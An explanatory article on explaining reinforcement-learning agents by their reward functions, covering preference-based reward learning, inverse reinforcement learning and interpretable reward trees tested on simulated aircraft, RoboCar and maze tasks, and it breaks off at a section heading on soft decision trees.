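# Explaining an Agent's Behaviour by Its Learned Reward Function

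## What does it mean to explain an agent by its reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program acting in a game, a simulation or a robot's body, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers use the reward function, the rule that produces this number, to specify what they want from the agent, such as points scored, a parcel delivered or an answer that readers like. Most of these agents are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to answer such questions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they try to explain an agent's policy as a whole,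 one stretch of its behaviour, or a single action.

Some of these explanations are based on the agent's reward. If an agent acts to collect reward, then knowing what earns reward should help a lot in understanding why the agent acts as it does. How much it helps depends on some assumptions, which are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### A courier and a wet floor

A courier robot stands at a junction in an office building, holding a parcel. It gets a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel, loses 1 for every step it takes, and loses 6 if it crosses a wet floor. It can take a 3-step route that crosses a wet floor or a 7-step route that stays dry.

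The robot's situation at a given moment is its *state* $s$, here simply where it is, and what it does next is its *action* $a$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state $s'$. Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the *return*,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the wet route returns $10 - 3 - 6 = 1$ and the dry route returns $10 - 7 = 3$.

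A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. At the junction, heading into the dry corridor has an action value of 3 and heading for the wet floor has an action value of 1, provided the robot carries on to the delivery point in either case. The first step gives a reward of $-1$ in both directions, so the two actions differ only in their later rewards, which the action value includes.

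The robot went the long way round because the dry route returns 3 and the wet one returns 1. The detour takes four extra steps but avoids a penalty of 6. If the penalty were lowered to 3, the wet route would return 4 instead of 1, and the robot should walk straight through the water. The switch comes at a penalty of 4. This dependence justifies saying that the penalty explains the detour, because it lets us predict what the robot would have done under a different penalty.

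Economists value inferred preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would buy and trade cars under other taxes.

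### What the explanation takes for granted

Explaining an agent by its reward function means saying that it did A because A leads to the outcome with the highest return. This assumes a particular reward function, a model of how the world responds to actions, and an agent that is good at optimising. If any of these assumptions is false, the explanation can be wrong and still sound plausible.

The premise about the reward includes the discount. Leave the courier's rewards alone, set $\gamma$ to 0.8, and suppose the wet patch lies on the second step of its route. The dry route now returns about −1.33 and the wet route −0.84, so the robot should get wet, although nobody has touched the penalty. (Standing still is no way out, at a cost of 1 per step for ever.)

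An agent's behaviour also depends on the world. Suppose a door in the dry corridor is shut half the time, and waiting for it to open takes six steps. The expected return of the dry route drops from 3 to 0, so the wet route becomes the better choice, even though the reward function and the agent's competence are the same. More precisely, behaviour depends on how the agent expects the world to respond, and those expectations may be wrong. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that an agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. When the reward is beyond dispute, researchers can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention work on professional tennis players, for whom winning the game plausibly counts as 1 and losing as 0, so the direction of their serves gives evidence of what they believe about their chances.

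People most easily forget the premise that the agent is competent. A courier may cross the wet floor only because it never tried the dry corridor during training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, described how this problem hampers the usual way of testing a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. If the agent fails, the reward may be wrong, or training may have produced a poor policy for a good reward, and the failure alone often doesn't show which.

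The problem is worse if we drop the premise altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine an agent's reward function and its way of acting on it. Suppose we reverse the sign of all the courier's rewards, so that it loses 10 for a delivery and gains 1 per step and 6 for a wet floor, and assume that it always picks the route with the *lowest* return. The wet route now returns −1 and the dry route −3, so the robot still takes the dry route. Nobody would believe this account of a courier, but we reject it because of a prior judgement about what sort of agent the courier is, which we could not get from its behaviour however long we watched.

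In one kind of agent, all three premises correspond to separate parts of the program. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses such an agent, called a *planner*, to fly a simulated aircraft. One component predicts how the aircraft will respond to a sequence of actions, another scores the predicted transitions with the reward function, and a third searches for the sequence with the highest expected return up to a fixed horizon. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence and then plans again. Someone who doubts an explanation of this agent can inspect the prediction, the score and the search separately. An ordinary policy network maps states directly to actions and isn't divided in this way.

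### Where a learned reward comes from

Somebody wrote the numbers in the courier's reward function, 10, 1 and 6, by hand. For many tasks, nobody knows what to write. Rawat and Rust repeat the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An algorithm can instead fit a *learned reward function* to human data, which mostly take one of two forms.

In *preference-based reward learning*, people look at pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) and say which they prefer. Bewley and colleagues point to experiments in which people found such comparisons easier than absolute scores and made them more consistently, partly because they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind. To get from comparisons to rewards, the algorithm needs an assumption about how a preference arises. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. If trajectory $i$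 has return $G_i$ and trajectory $j$ has return $G_j$ under the reward function $R$, then the probability that a person prefers $j$ is

$$P(j \succ i \mid R) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big((G_i - G_j)/\beta\big)}.$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how noisy the person's choices are. With $\beta = 1$, a judge who shares the courier's reward function would prefer the dry route, whose return is higher by 2, about 88% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers this to about 73%. If the returns are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either route.

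Learning uses the formula in reverse. The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable, usually by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all of them. Suppose that 88 of 100 judges prefer the dry route. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the gap between the two returns must be close to 2, and if the delivery bonus and the step cost are already known, the penalty is about 6. This estimate is finite because some judges disagreed; if all 100 had preferred the dry route, a larger penalty would always have fit the judgements better.

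The other source is demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An observer can infer rather little from optimal behaviour alone, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a flawless courier takes the dry route, an observer who knows everything except the penalty learns only that it is at least 4; it could be 5 or 500. Later methods mostly assume a noisy demonstrator, who chooses an action or a trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The demonstrator's occasional lapses then give information about how strong the preferences are, as the dissenting judges do.

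The mathematics is nearly the same in the two cases, but Bradley-Terry assumes something about how well a person judges, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes something about how well a person performs. Many passengers can tell a smooth landing from a rough one but could not land an aircraft, and a reward function inferred from their attempts would misrepresent what they want.

However it arises, a learned reward function has what Bewley and colleagues call a "triple status". It is an explanatory model of what people prefer, a normative model of how the agent should behave, and a causal link between the two. For the courier, the 6 would summarise how much the office staff mind a wet robot, specify what the robot should avoid, and cause the detour once the robot trains on it or plans with it.

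A learned reward function can explain an agent correctly while misdescribing the people whose preferences it was learned from. Suppose every wet floor in the staff's comparisons was also in a crowded corridor, and the staff minded the crowd rather than the water. The penalty on water would then misdescribe the staff's preferences, but it would still explain why the robot goes round puddles. A correct explanation of the agent can therefore expose a mistake about the people. Bewley and colleagues worried that nobody could notice such mistakes inside a neural network, so they learned their rewards as small decision trees of readable rules.

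### Why read the reward and not the policy?

The usual argument is that the reward is simpler than the policy. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Three numbers define the courier's task, while its full policy needs an instruction for every square of floor in the building. Moving the delivery point changes most of those instructions but none of the three numbers. The old policy is useless in a new building, but the reward carries over if it is the right reward and not one that happened to fit the old building.

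Michaud and colleagues illustrated the argument with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. A local friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the drive will end. The goal takes far fewer words to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues expected this gap to widen over time, as the policies of more capable agents grew steadily harder to understand while human objectives stayed about as complicated as they are now. They still thought human objectives were too complicated to write down by hand. They also wanted people to keep studying policies, since the reward function doesn't show flaws caused by poor optimisation.

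The airport example depends on the friend being a competent driver who knows the way. It also requires, among other things, a goal that a reward function can express. Reinforcement learning commonly assumes that every goal can be treated as maximising some reward signal, which is known as the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's dogmas and calls for reconsidering it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives grounds for doubt by proving that, in some environments, some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the present step and not on the history before it.

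In a simple example, the courier robot passes two junctions, and its manager wants it to turn the same way at both but doesn't mind which way. The state records only which junction the robot is at, so the reward function assigns one number to each turn at each junction, four in all. The returns of left-left and right-right add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the returns of left-right and right-left. The two matching routes therefore can't both have higher returns than the two mixed ones. Letting the state record the first turn solves the problem but makes the state more complicated.

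The reward also has to actually be simpler than the policy, and learning doesn't guarantee that. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function for routes that Google Maps learned from 110 million trips, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, but it has 360 million parameters, and nobody will understand a driver's choices by reading it. Rawat and Rust also give a degenerate case, the reward $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is high for whatever the agent is likely to do. It fits any behaviour perfectly but is exactly as complicated as the policy, and it can explain a robot's left turn only by the fact that the robot was likely to turn left.

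Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations of an agent's behaviour does not separate good reward functions from bad ones. For any sensible pairing of a reward with a way of acting on it, there are simpler degenerate pairings, and the sign-reversed pairing is about as simple as the sensible one. So although simplicity is a good reason to read a reward function one already has, it is a poor guide to which reward function an agent has.

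### Three things called "the agent's reward"

The phrase "the agent's reward function" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *training reward* is the function that produced the reward values during learning. It is part of the agent's history, and anyone with access to the training code can look it up. An *inferred reward* is a model that an observer fits to behaviour. It may predict very well without matching anything inside the agent. The Danish car owners, for example, had no training code, and Ng and Russell meant their method partly for natural systems. An *internal goal* is something the agent itself represents and that steers its choices as it makes them.

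In a planner like the one that flew the simulated aircraft, the training reward and the internal goal are the same object, because the program looks up the reward each time it chooses. A policy network doesn't look up the reward when it chooses. If someone changes the courier's penalty from 6 to 3, a planning courier takes the wet route at its next decision, but a courier that runs on a trained network keeps to the dry corridor until someone retrains it, because the penalty affected the network's weights only during training.

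The network's weights may respond to something other than water. Suppose that every dry floor in training had a carpet. The training reward penalises water, and an observer watching the robot infers a penalty of at least 4 for it, but the network may be steering by carpet. The robot's behaviour would not reveal this until a pipe burst under a carpet. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents in fact pursue their training reward. If the network does steer by carpet, telling the office staff that the robot avoids water because of a penalty of 6 would be plausible but not *faithful*, since a faithful explanation reports what the system actually computes. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warned against such plausible rationalisations because they can make people trust an agent more without any basis in how it decides.

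## How is a reward function learned as a tree of readable rules?

Pilots of fast jets can recognise good handling but often can't explain what made it good. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes a way to capture that knowledge by asking an expert only which of two flights is better. The method stores the result as a *reward tree*, a learned reward function that other people can read and dispute. Bewley and Lecue (2022) introduced reward trees in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*.

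A reward tree is a decision tree that assigns a reward to each transition (a state, an action and the next state). Each transition is described by a list of features, such as altitude or distance to another aircraft. The transition starts at the top of the tree, where a rule checks one feature against a threshold, such as whether altitude is below 50, and sends it left or right. Further rules do the same until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds a number that is the reward. The rules divide the feature space into boxes, and all transitions in the same box get the same reward.

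Before reward trees, researchers mostly chose between two kinds of learned reward. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which is easy to read, but it can't express a sudden penalty below a certain altitude unless someone has already supplied "below that altitude" as a feature. A neural network can express almost any reward but is too hard to read. Trees are a compromise because they can represent sudden jumps and combinations of conditions, and a small tree is short enough to read.

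### From preferences to rules

A tree of hard rules is difficult to train by gradient descent, because shifting a threshold slightly usually moves no recorded transition from one box to another, which leaves the gradient at zero. Softer trees avoid this problem, and *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) uses them for reward learning. Bewley, Lawry and Richards kept to hard rules on single features, because each rule in the gradient-trained trees they considered combines many features, which makes it far harder to read. As a result, their algorithm can't fit the whole tree to the preferences at once. It works through four smaller problems: estimating returns, setting leaf rewards, growing the tree and pruning it.

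**Estimating returns.** The algorithm first gives each trajectory $i$ a single number $g_i$, its estimated return, without using any information about what happened inside the trajectory. It adjusts these numbers until the Bradley-Terry model fits the recorded preferences as closely as possible. This is much like rating chess players from their results. The aircraft experiments below used 200 trajectories and 1,000 preferences, so each trajectory was in ten comparisons on average, and about 95% of the possible pairs were never compared.

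If the preferences never contradict each other, spreading the estimates further apart always improves the fit, as with the unanimous judges of the wet floor. The algorithm therefore stops when the improvement becomes negligible. It then rescales the estimates and shifts them so that they are all positive or all negative. The sign matters when an episode can end early. In a landing task that ends when the aircraft reaches the runway, positive rewards would reward the agent for delaying the landing, so Bewley and colleagues used negative ones.

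The original algorithm used a different model of preferences, developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Bewley and Lecue had tried Bradley-Terry first and found that it gave a few trajectories estimates orders of magnitude higher than the rest, and that one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking. The later work fitted Bradley-Terry by gradient descent and found that the choice of model made little difference.

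**Setting the leaf rewards.** An agent needs a reward for every step, so the algorithm has to divide each trajectory's return among its steps. It does this in the simplest possible way, by spreading the return evenly. The reward of a leaf is then the average over all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,\dfrac{g_i}{T_i}}{\sum_i n_{il}},$$

where $T_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$ and $n_{il}$ is the number of steps it spends in leaf $l$.

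Take two recorded trips of the courier robot, each four steps long, with estimated returns of 8 and 2. The better trip spends three steps on dry floor and one on wet floor, and the worse trip does the opposite. Each step of the better trip is worth $8/4 = 2$ and each step of the worse trip is worth $2/4 = 0.5$. If the tree has one leaf for dry floor and one for wet floor, the dry leaf gets

$$\frac{3\times 2 + 1\times 0.5}{4} = 1.625,$$

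and the wet leaf gets $(1\times 2 + 3\times 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. Under these rewards the better trip returns 5.75 and the worse one 4.25. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 6 to 1.5, because the one wet step of the good trip earned as much credit as its dry ones.

Bewley and Lecue chose to spread reward evenly across a trajectory's steps after trying more sophisticated methods. Fitting the leaf rewards by least squares gave extreme values to leaves that only an unusually good or bad trajectory had visited, sometimes for a single step. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating individual video-game players from their teams' results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It produced plausible rewards for a fixed tree but would have taken on the order of seconds for each candidate rule. They justify the even spread by arguing that nobody knows in advance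 which steps made a trajectory preferred.

The method also assumes that people judge a trajectory by adding up its steps with equal weight. Bewley and Lecue doubted this, since people remember endings and intense moments best and may give credit for something the agent nearly did. They kept the assumption because it makes the mathematics tractable.

The algorithm grows the tree from a single leaf, adding one rule at a time. To choose a rule, it tries every leaf, every feature and every midpoint between neighbouring recorded values of that feature. For each candidate, it recomputes the leaf rewards and counts how many recorded preferences the new tree would predict wrongly. It adds the rule that leaves the fewest errors and repeats the search until no single rule reduces the errors or the tree has 100 leaves.

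In the courier example, the single starting leaf has a reward of 1.25, so both trips return 5, and a tie counts as an error. A rule that separates wet floor from dry floor removes the error. But if every dry square also had a carpet, a rule about carpets would remove it too, and the preferences could not be used to choose between the two rules.

Bewley and Lecue originally chose the rule that made the estimates within each leaf as uniform as possible, as standard regression trees do. This is faster to compute, but making leaves uniform is only loosely related to getting the preferences right.

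**Pruning.** The algorithm next removes rules one at a time, always the one whose removal does the least harm, until a single leaf remains. From this sequence of ever smaller trees it keeps the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{errors} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how many errors an extra leaf must correct to be included. Small trees are easier to read and may also be safer. Bewley and colleagues cite Tien and colleagues (2022), who found that reward models with more capacity are more prone to *causal confusion*, which means rewarding something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data.

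The stages run in a loop with the agent. The agent completes an episode under the current tree, the judge compares the new trajectory with some earlier ones, and the algorithm grows a new tree from all the preferences so far. Bewley and colleagues regrew the tree each time because extending the old one left poor early rules in place. Their agent was a planner, which kept the loop short. On one of the flying tasks, an agent that learned a policy network needed about 50,000 episodes to do as well as the planner did in 200. The 50,000 episodes took nine hours, and a human judge would have spent most of that time waiting.

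### What the rules cost in the air

Bewley and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks in a simplified flight simulator. In *Follow*, the agent turns its jet around and joins another jet flying in a straight line. In *Chase*, it pursues a jet that manoeuvres at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In *Land*, it approaches a runway. Episodes last at most 20 or 25 steps of about a second each. The tree could use 30 features, which the researchers chose in consultation with aerospace engineers.

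No pilot took part. The preferences came from a synthetic *oracle*, a program that contains a hand-written reward function and always prefers the flight with the higher return. Pilots' time is expensive, and with an oracle the researchers knew the true reward and could measure how far the learned one fell short. Their measure is the regret ratio,

$$\frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}},$$

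where each $G$ is the return by the oracle's own reward function: for an agent that plans with that function, for one that plans with the learned reward, and for one that acts at random. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward served the agent as well as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means that it was no better than acting at random. These are the medians over ten repeats, each with 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories, from *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*:

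| Task | Neural network | Tree grown by preference errors | Tree grown by the original criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the readable reward, the agent falls short of its performance with the true reward by 4 or 5% on Chase and Land and by 12% on Follow, where 100% is the gap between random flying and flying with the true reward. The newer growth criterion performs better than the original on all three tasks and more than halves the shortfall on Follow.

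The negative number for the Chase network means that an agent planning with the learned reward scored slightly better, by the oracle's standard, than one planning with the oracle's own reward. The planner only looks ten steps ahead and searches imperfectly, so a reward that reflects progress along the way can guide it better than the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that something like this happened.

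It looks odd that trees do worst on Follow, which has the simplest oracle. Its reward is a plain weighted sum of three features:

$$r = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error}),$$

where the up error is the angle between the two jets' upward axes. A tree gives a constant reward within each box, so it can only imitate a smooth slope with a staircase. The oracles for Chase and Land have more terms and sudden jumps, which suit a tree better, and there the gap to the network is smaller. Bewley and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since three tasks can't establish it. They also didn't compare against a linear reward. On Follow, one could in principle have matched the oracle exactly with three weights, and it would have been easier to read than any tree.

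On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the oracle's preferences more accurately than the networks did but led to worse flying, so a reward function that predicts preferences more accurately does not always produce better behaviour.

Human judges make mistakes, so the researchers made the oracle err at random and give too much weight to the end of a flight. They also tried training on less data. Performance held up until about 20% of the preferences were wrong, and training on a quarter of the data worked nearly as well as using all of it. Networks still did better than trees in most of these tests, though the gap tended to narrow as conditions got worse. These results are encouraging for learning from people, but people's mistakes may not be random like the oracle's.

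### Reading the Chase tree

The performance figures show what a tree costs. To show what it buys, Bewley and colleagues took the Chase tree with the lowest regret ratio of the ten, at −0.011, and read it closely. It has 17 leaves and therefore 16 rules. The oracle behind it was

$$r = -\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\big).$$

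The sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction to its target, and the roll is how far the jet is banked. The square bracket is 1 when the jet is below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. So the ideal pursuer stays 20 units behind its target, points at it, keeps its wings level and never drops below 50.

The tree uses all four of these features, in broadly the right directions. One rule gives a low reward below an altitude of 50, which is the most important thing to get right for safety. The jet dropped below 50 in only eight of the 500 episodes flown with this tree.

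The tree did not learn the ideal distance. The lowest distance threshold in its rules is 43.3, so its distance rules do not distinguish a jet 40 units behind the target from one 5 units behind. The oracle would score the closer jet lower for crowding the target. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the preferences depended on this difference, and that choosing the comparisons more cleverly would help.

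Some rules use features that the oracle does not use in this task. One penalises a positive closing speed, which means that the target is getting away. The researchers therefore count this rule as causal confusion. The rule may still be useful, since a pursuer that is falling behind will soon be too far away, and this agent did slightly better than one with the true reward.

Reading the tree also revealed a nonsensical leaf, which gives a good reward to a position more than 73 units from the target. Only one recorded step fell into this leaf, and it came from the eighth-best flight of the 200. Because credit was spread evenly across each flight, this poor step received the average reward of an excellent flight. A neural network could make the same mistake, but nobody could trace it to a single step.

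A tree can also annotate a flight with a short text listing the rules that applied at each step. For flight 191, one of the rare ones that went too low, the text shows the reward gradually rising over the first 16 steps as the jet closes to between 43.3 and 73 units from its target, then collapsing when the altitude falls below 50. A trainee pilot could use a commentary like this on their own flying. Bewley and colleagues knew of no way to extract anything so compact from a network.

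The even spread of credit, which caused the nonsensical leaf, also makes it possible to examine why a leaf has its reward. If the other features are ignored, the low-altitude region holds 30 recorded steps from four flights. Its low reward is the weighted average of those four flights' estimates, which come from the preferences. The researchers found 49 preferences between a flight that had entered this region and one that had visited the neighbouring region above the threshold. In all 49, the oracle preferred the flight that had stayed out of the low region, although some of those flights were poor overall.

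A sceptical engineer could trace the rule back to those 49 supporting comparisons and ask the judge about any that looked wrong. The comparisons don't fully explain the leaf's reward, because each flight's estimate depends on every preference in the data, directly or through other flights. They also compare whole flights, which differed in more than altitude.

This reading was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers picked the best of the ten trees and could compare it with the oracle's formula. With a real pilot as the judge, there would be no formula, and the reader would notice that the tree has no rule about getting too close only if they already knew that a good pursuer keeps some distance.

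### A car that was paid to face the wrong way

Bewley and Lecue did use human judgements, but on simpler tasks. They recruited 62 people, some with expertise in reinforcement learning and some with no relevant background. Each person compared ten pairs of short looping videos for each of four tasks, which gave 620 labels per task. The videos showed an earlier agent trained on a hand-written reward that the participants never saw.

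The method worked on two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In both, an agent trained on the learned tree scored nearly as well on the hand-written reward as one trained on a tree learned from synthetic preferences. The learned reward for the pole task was highest when the pole was upright and moving slowly, as one would hope.

The algorithm failed on the other two tasks, and the trees showed how. In one task, a maze with food in a top corner, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third, so the agent went there and had no reason to continue to the food. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third had continued to the food, and people had preferred them. Because the algorithm spread credit evenly over the steps, it could not identify the food as the goal.

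The other failure was in RoboCar, where a small simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding four obstacles. After training on the learned reward, the car sometimes drove to the goal. At other times it made no move towards the goal and seemed only to stay near the horizontal line through its starting point. Someone watching might have blamed the training, the steering or the obstacles, but the tree gave a more specific explanation.

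Its top two rules sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further away, the rules went wrong. They penalised the car for leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the vertical axis, and inside that corridor they rewarded it for facing away from the goal, by more than about 124 degrees.

The corridor rule came from the way episodes start. The goal appears in a random place, but the car always starts in the middle, facing right, so goals on the right are the easiest to reach. In most successful trajectories in the data, the car drove straight ahead and hardly ever left the corridor, so staying in the corridor was correlated with success even though it didn't cause it.

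The rule about facing away arose because many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, and then drove to it quickly. Many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal, hit an obstacle and stayed there. An episode lasts 200 steps, so a car that gets stuck at step 20 adds 180 steps of "far from the goal and facing it" to the data, all with the low estimate of a failed trajectory. As a result, most of the data on cars that were far from the goal and facing it came from failed trajectories.

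A rule that penalised touching an obstacle would have captured what went wrong, and the tree could have used one because obstacle contact was among its features. Bewley and Lecue don't know why it didn't, but they guess that participants didn't penalise collisions consistently enough. The tree also contained a lopsided rule about bearing, which they couldn't explain and attributed to chance.

The leaves also show how the bad rules affected training. Within about 50 episodes the agent had learned to avoid the penalised regions. After that it explored little and mostly collected moderate rewards elsewhere. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 and then declined. Bewley and Lecue compared two episodes near the end of training, both in the top tenth by learned reward. The car reached the goal in one, but in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and stayed in a single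 rewarded leaf throughout. Both counted as successes by learned return, so they could be distinguished only by breaking the return down by leaf.

Unbalanced data, which Bewley and Lecue blame, can't be the whole explanation. They had also run RoboCar with the same recorded trajectories and 600 preferences from a synthetic oracle, and that agent did as well as the one trained on the hand-written reward. Both runs had the imbalance, but they differed in their labels and choice of pairs. The oracle was consistent, and during its run the algorithm could update the tree and select the trajectories with the most uncertain or optimistic reward estimates. The survey ran over the internet for a week without updates, so its pairs were essentially random. Bewley and Lecue thought updates would probably have improved the result. The imbalance made the wrong rules possible, and the human labels, or the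 poorer choice of pairs, did not rule them out.

Letting people judge the agent while it learns should help, because they can mark down a bad habit as soon as it appears. When Bewley and Lecue learned the RoboCar reward this way, again with an oracle, the reward from one run they examined favoured being near the goal and facing *towards* it. In the maze, a human judge (one of the two authors) gave 600 preferences, first over 100 episodes and then, in a second run, over 300. After the first run, the area of highest reward extended past the edges of the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short. After the second, the area stayed within those edges. Live feedback doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, as the same judge's first attempt at the spacecraft task led to crash landings.

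### How far does the readability go?

These cases are good evidence that trees help to find mistakes. They don't establish how readable reward trees are in general, and the experimental conditions favoured trees in a few ways.

Trees become harder to read as they grow. Bewley and colleagues describe trees of about 20 leaves as "globally interpretable", meaning that a person can understand the whole function and not just one path through it. None of these experiments tested that by showing people a tree and asking what the agent would do. The survey participants judged videos and did not read any trees.

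A reader can explain the reward of a single step by following one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. This stays manageable in a large tree, since a balanced tree of 100 leaves has paths of only about seven rules. Checking that the tree never rewards something dangerous is more work, because the reader has to look at every leaf. To learn what the agent will trade for what, the reader has to compare leaves with each other, and the number of pairs rises from 136 with 17 leaves to 4,950 with 100. The commentary on flight 191 would still be manageable with a much bigger tree, but somebody had to look through all the distance rules to discover that none goes below 43.3.

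The pruning constant also partly determines the structure of a small tree. Bewley and Lecue found that the final structure was sometimes quite sensitive to this constant, so a slightly different setting could have produced different rules, also readable, from the same preferences. A person who sees only one of these trees may take its rules for facts about what the judges wanted.

Readability also depends on the features. A pilot can understand "altitude below 50" because somebody put altitude on the list of features. If the inputs had been the pixels of a camera image, the rules would have been about the brightness of particular pixels, and even a tree of five leaves would have been unreadable. In the aircraft experiments, the 30 features included every quantity in the oracles' formulas, so the algorithm only had to find the right ones. With a real pilot, nobody could be sure that the list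 was complete. If something the pilot cares about is missing, the algorithm has to use a listed feature that correlates with it, and the resulting rule will look just as clear as a correct one.

Even with good features, how readable a reward tree is depends a good deal on whether the thing people care about is box-shaped, meaning that limits on single features can describe it. A driver's preference for staying further behind the car ahead at higher speed is simple to state, but rules on single features can only approximate it with a series of steps, each pairing a minimum speed with a minimum distance. In the maze, the food region is a box. In one run there with oracle feedback, a tree of nine leaves put the borders of its best region at 7.95 and 8.06, when the true ones were both at 8.

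The remaining difficulty is that the rules explain the reward but not the manoeuvre. In eight of the 500 flights, the jet went below an altitude of 50 even though the tree had the right threshold and penalty, and the tree doesn't show why. The planner may have mispredicted where its controls would take the jet, its search may have missed a better sequence of actions, or the trouble may have started before the low altitude came within its ten-step horizon. The tree doesn't explain the manoeuvres in good flights either. On Follow, the agent makes one banked turn and then straightens up. The tree shows that being close and level is rewarded, but understanding why a single banked turn achieves this requires knowing how the aircraft responds to its controls.

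In this system, an ensemble of five neural networks supplies that knowledge. Explaining a particular turn therefore requires both the readable reward and the networks' unreadable model of flight. Bewley and colleagues proposed to partly address this by describing each plan as a path through the leaves of the tree, so that a reader could compare the chosen path with the rejected ones. This would show which rewards the agent expected from each plan, but the reader would still have to trust the networks' predictions.

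## What other readable forms can a learned reward take?

A reward tree made of hard rules needs someone to supply good features, and it can only approximate a smooth preference in steps. Other readable forms relax these limits, usually with drawbacks of their own. A tree with soft rules can take images as input. A formula can express a smooth preference directly. A computer program can do arithmetic, read text and keep track of what has already happened.

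### Trees with soft rules

At each node, a *differentiable decision tree* sends its input down both branches at once, in proportions that add up to 1. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown calculate the proportion that goes left at node $i$ as

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $x$ is the whole input written as a list of numbers, $w_i$ is a list of weights, $b_i$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the split sharper. Multiplying the proportions along the path to a leaf gives the share of the input that arrives there. The reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by these shares.

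If a tree has one node and two leaves, worth 1 and 0, and the node sends 80% of a state to the first leaf, the state's reward is 0.8. A small change in a weight might make it 0.81, so the gradient is no longer zero, and an algorithm can train all the nodes and leaves together on the recorded preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model. This joint training replaces the separate stages of Bewley and colleagues' method. It also removes the even spread of credit across a trajectory's steps, because it can give them whatever rewards best fit the preferences.

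The designer still has to specify which rewards the leaves can hold. The designer can list the permitted values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let each leaf learn which to use, or set only a minimum and a maximum and let each leaf learn a value in between.

A node in a soft tree puts a weight on every input, so it has no one-line rule like "altitude below 50" and takes extra technique to read. If the tree has only two inputs, a heat map can show the routing probability for every combination of them. For a small image, Kalra and Brown start from a blank picture, switch each pixel on and off, and record how much the routing probability changes. For video games, they sort recorded screens from most strongly routed left to most strongly routed right, and look for what changes along the row. A person then has to put the difference into words, such as "more bricks are missing", and this description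 is a hypothesis about the node that could be wrong.

### Faults that the soft trees exposed

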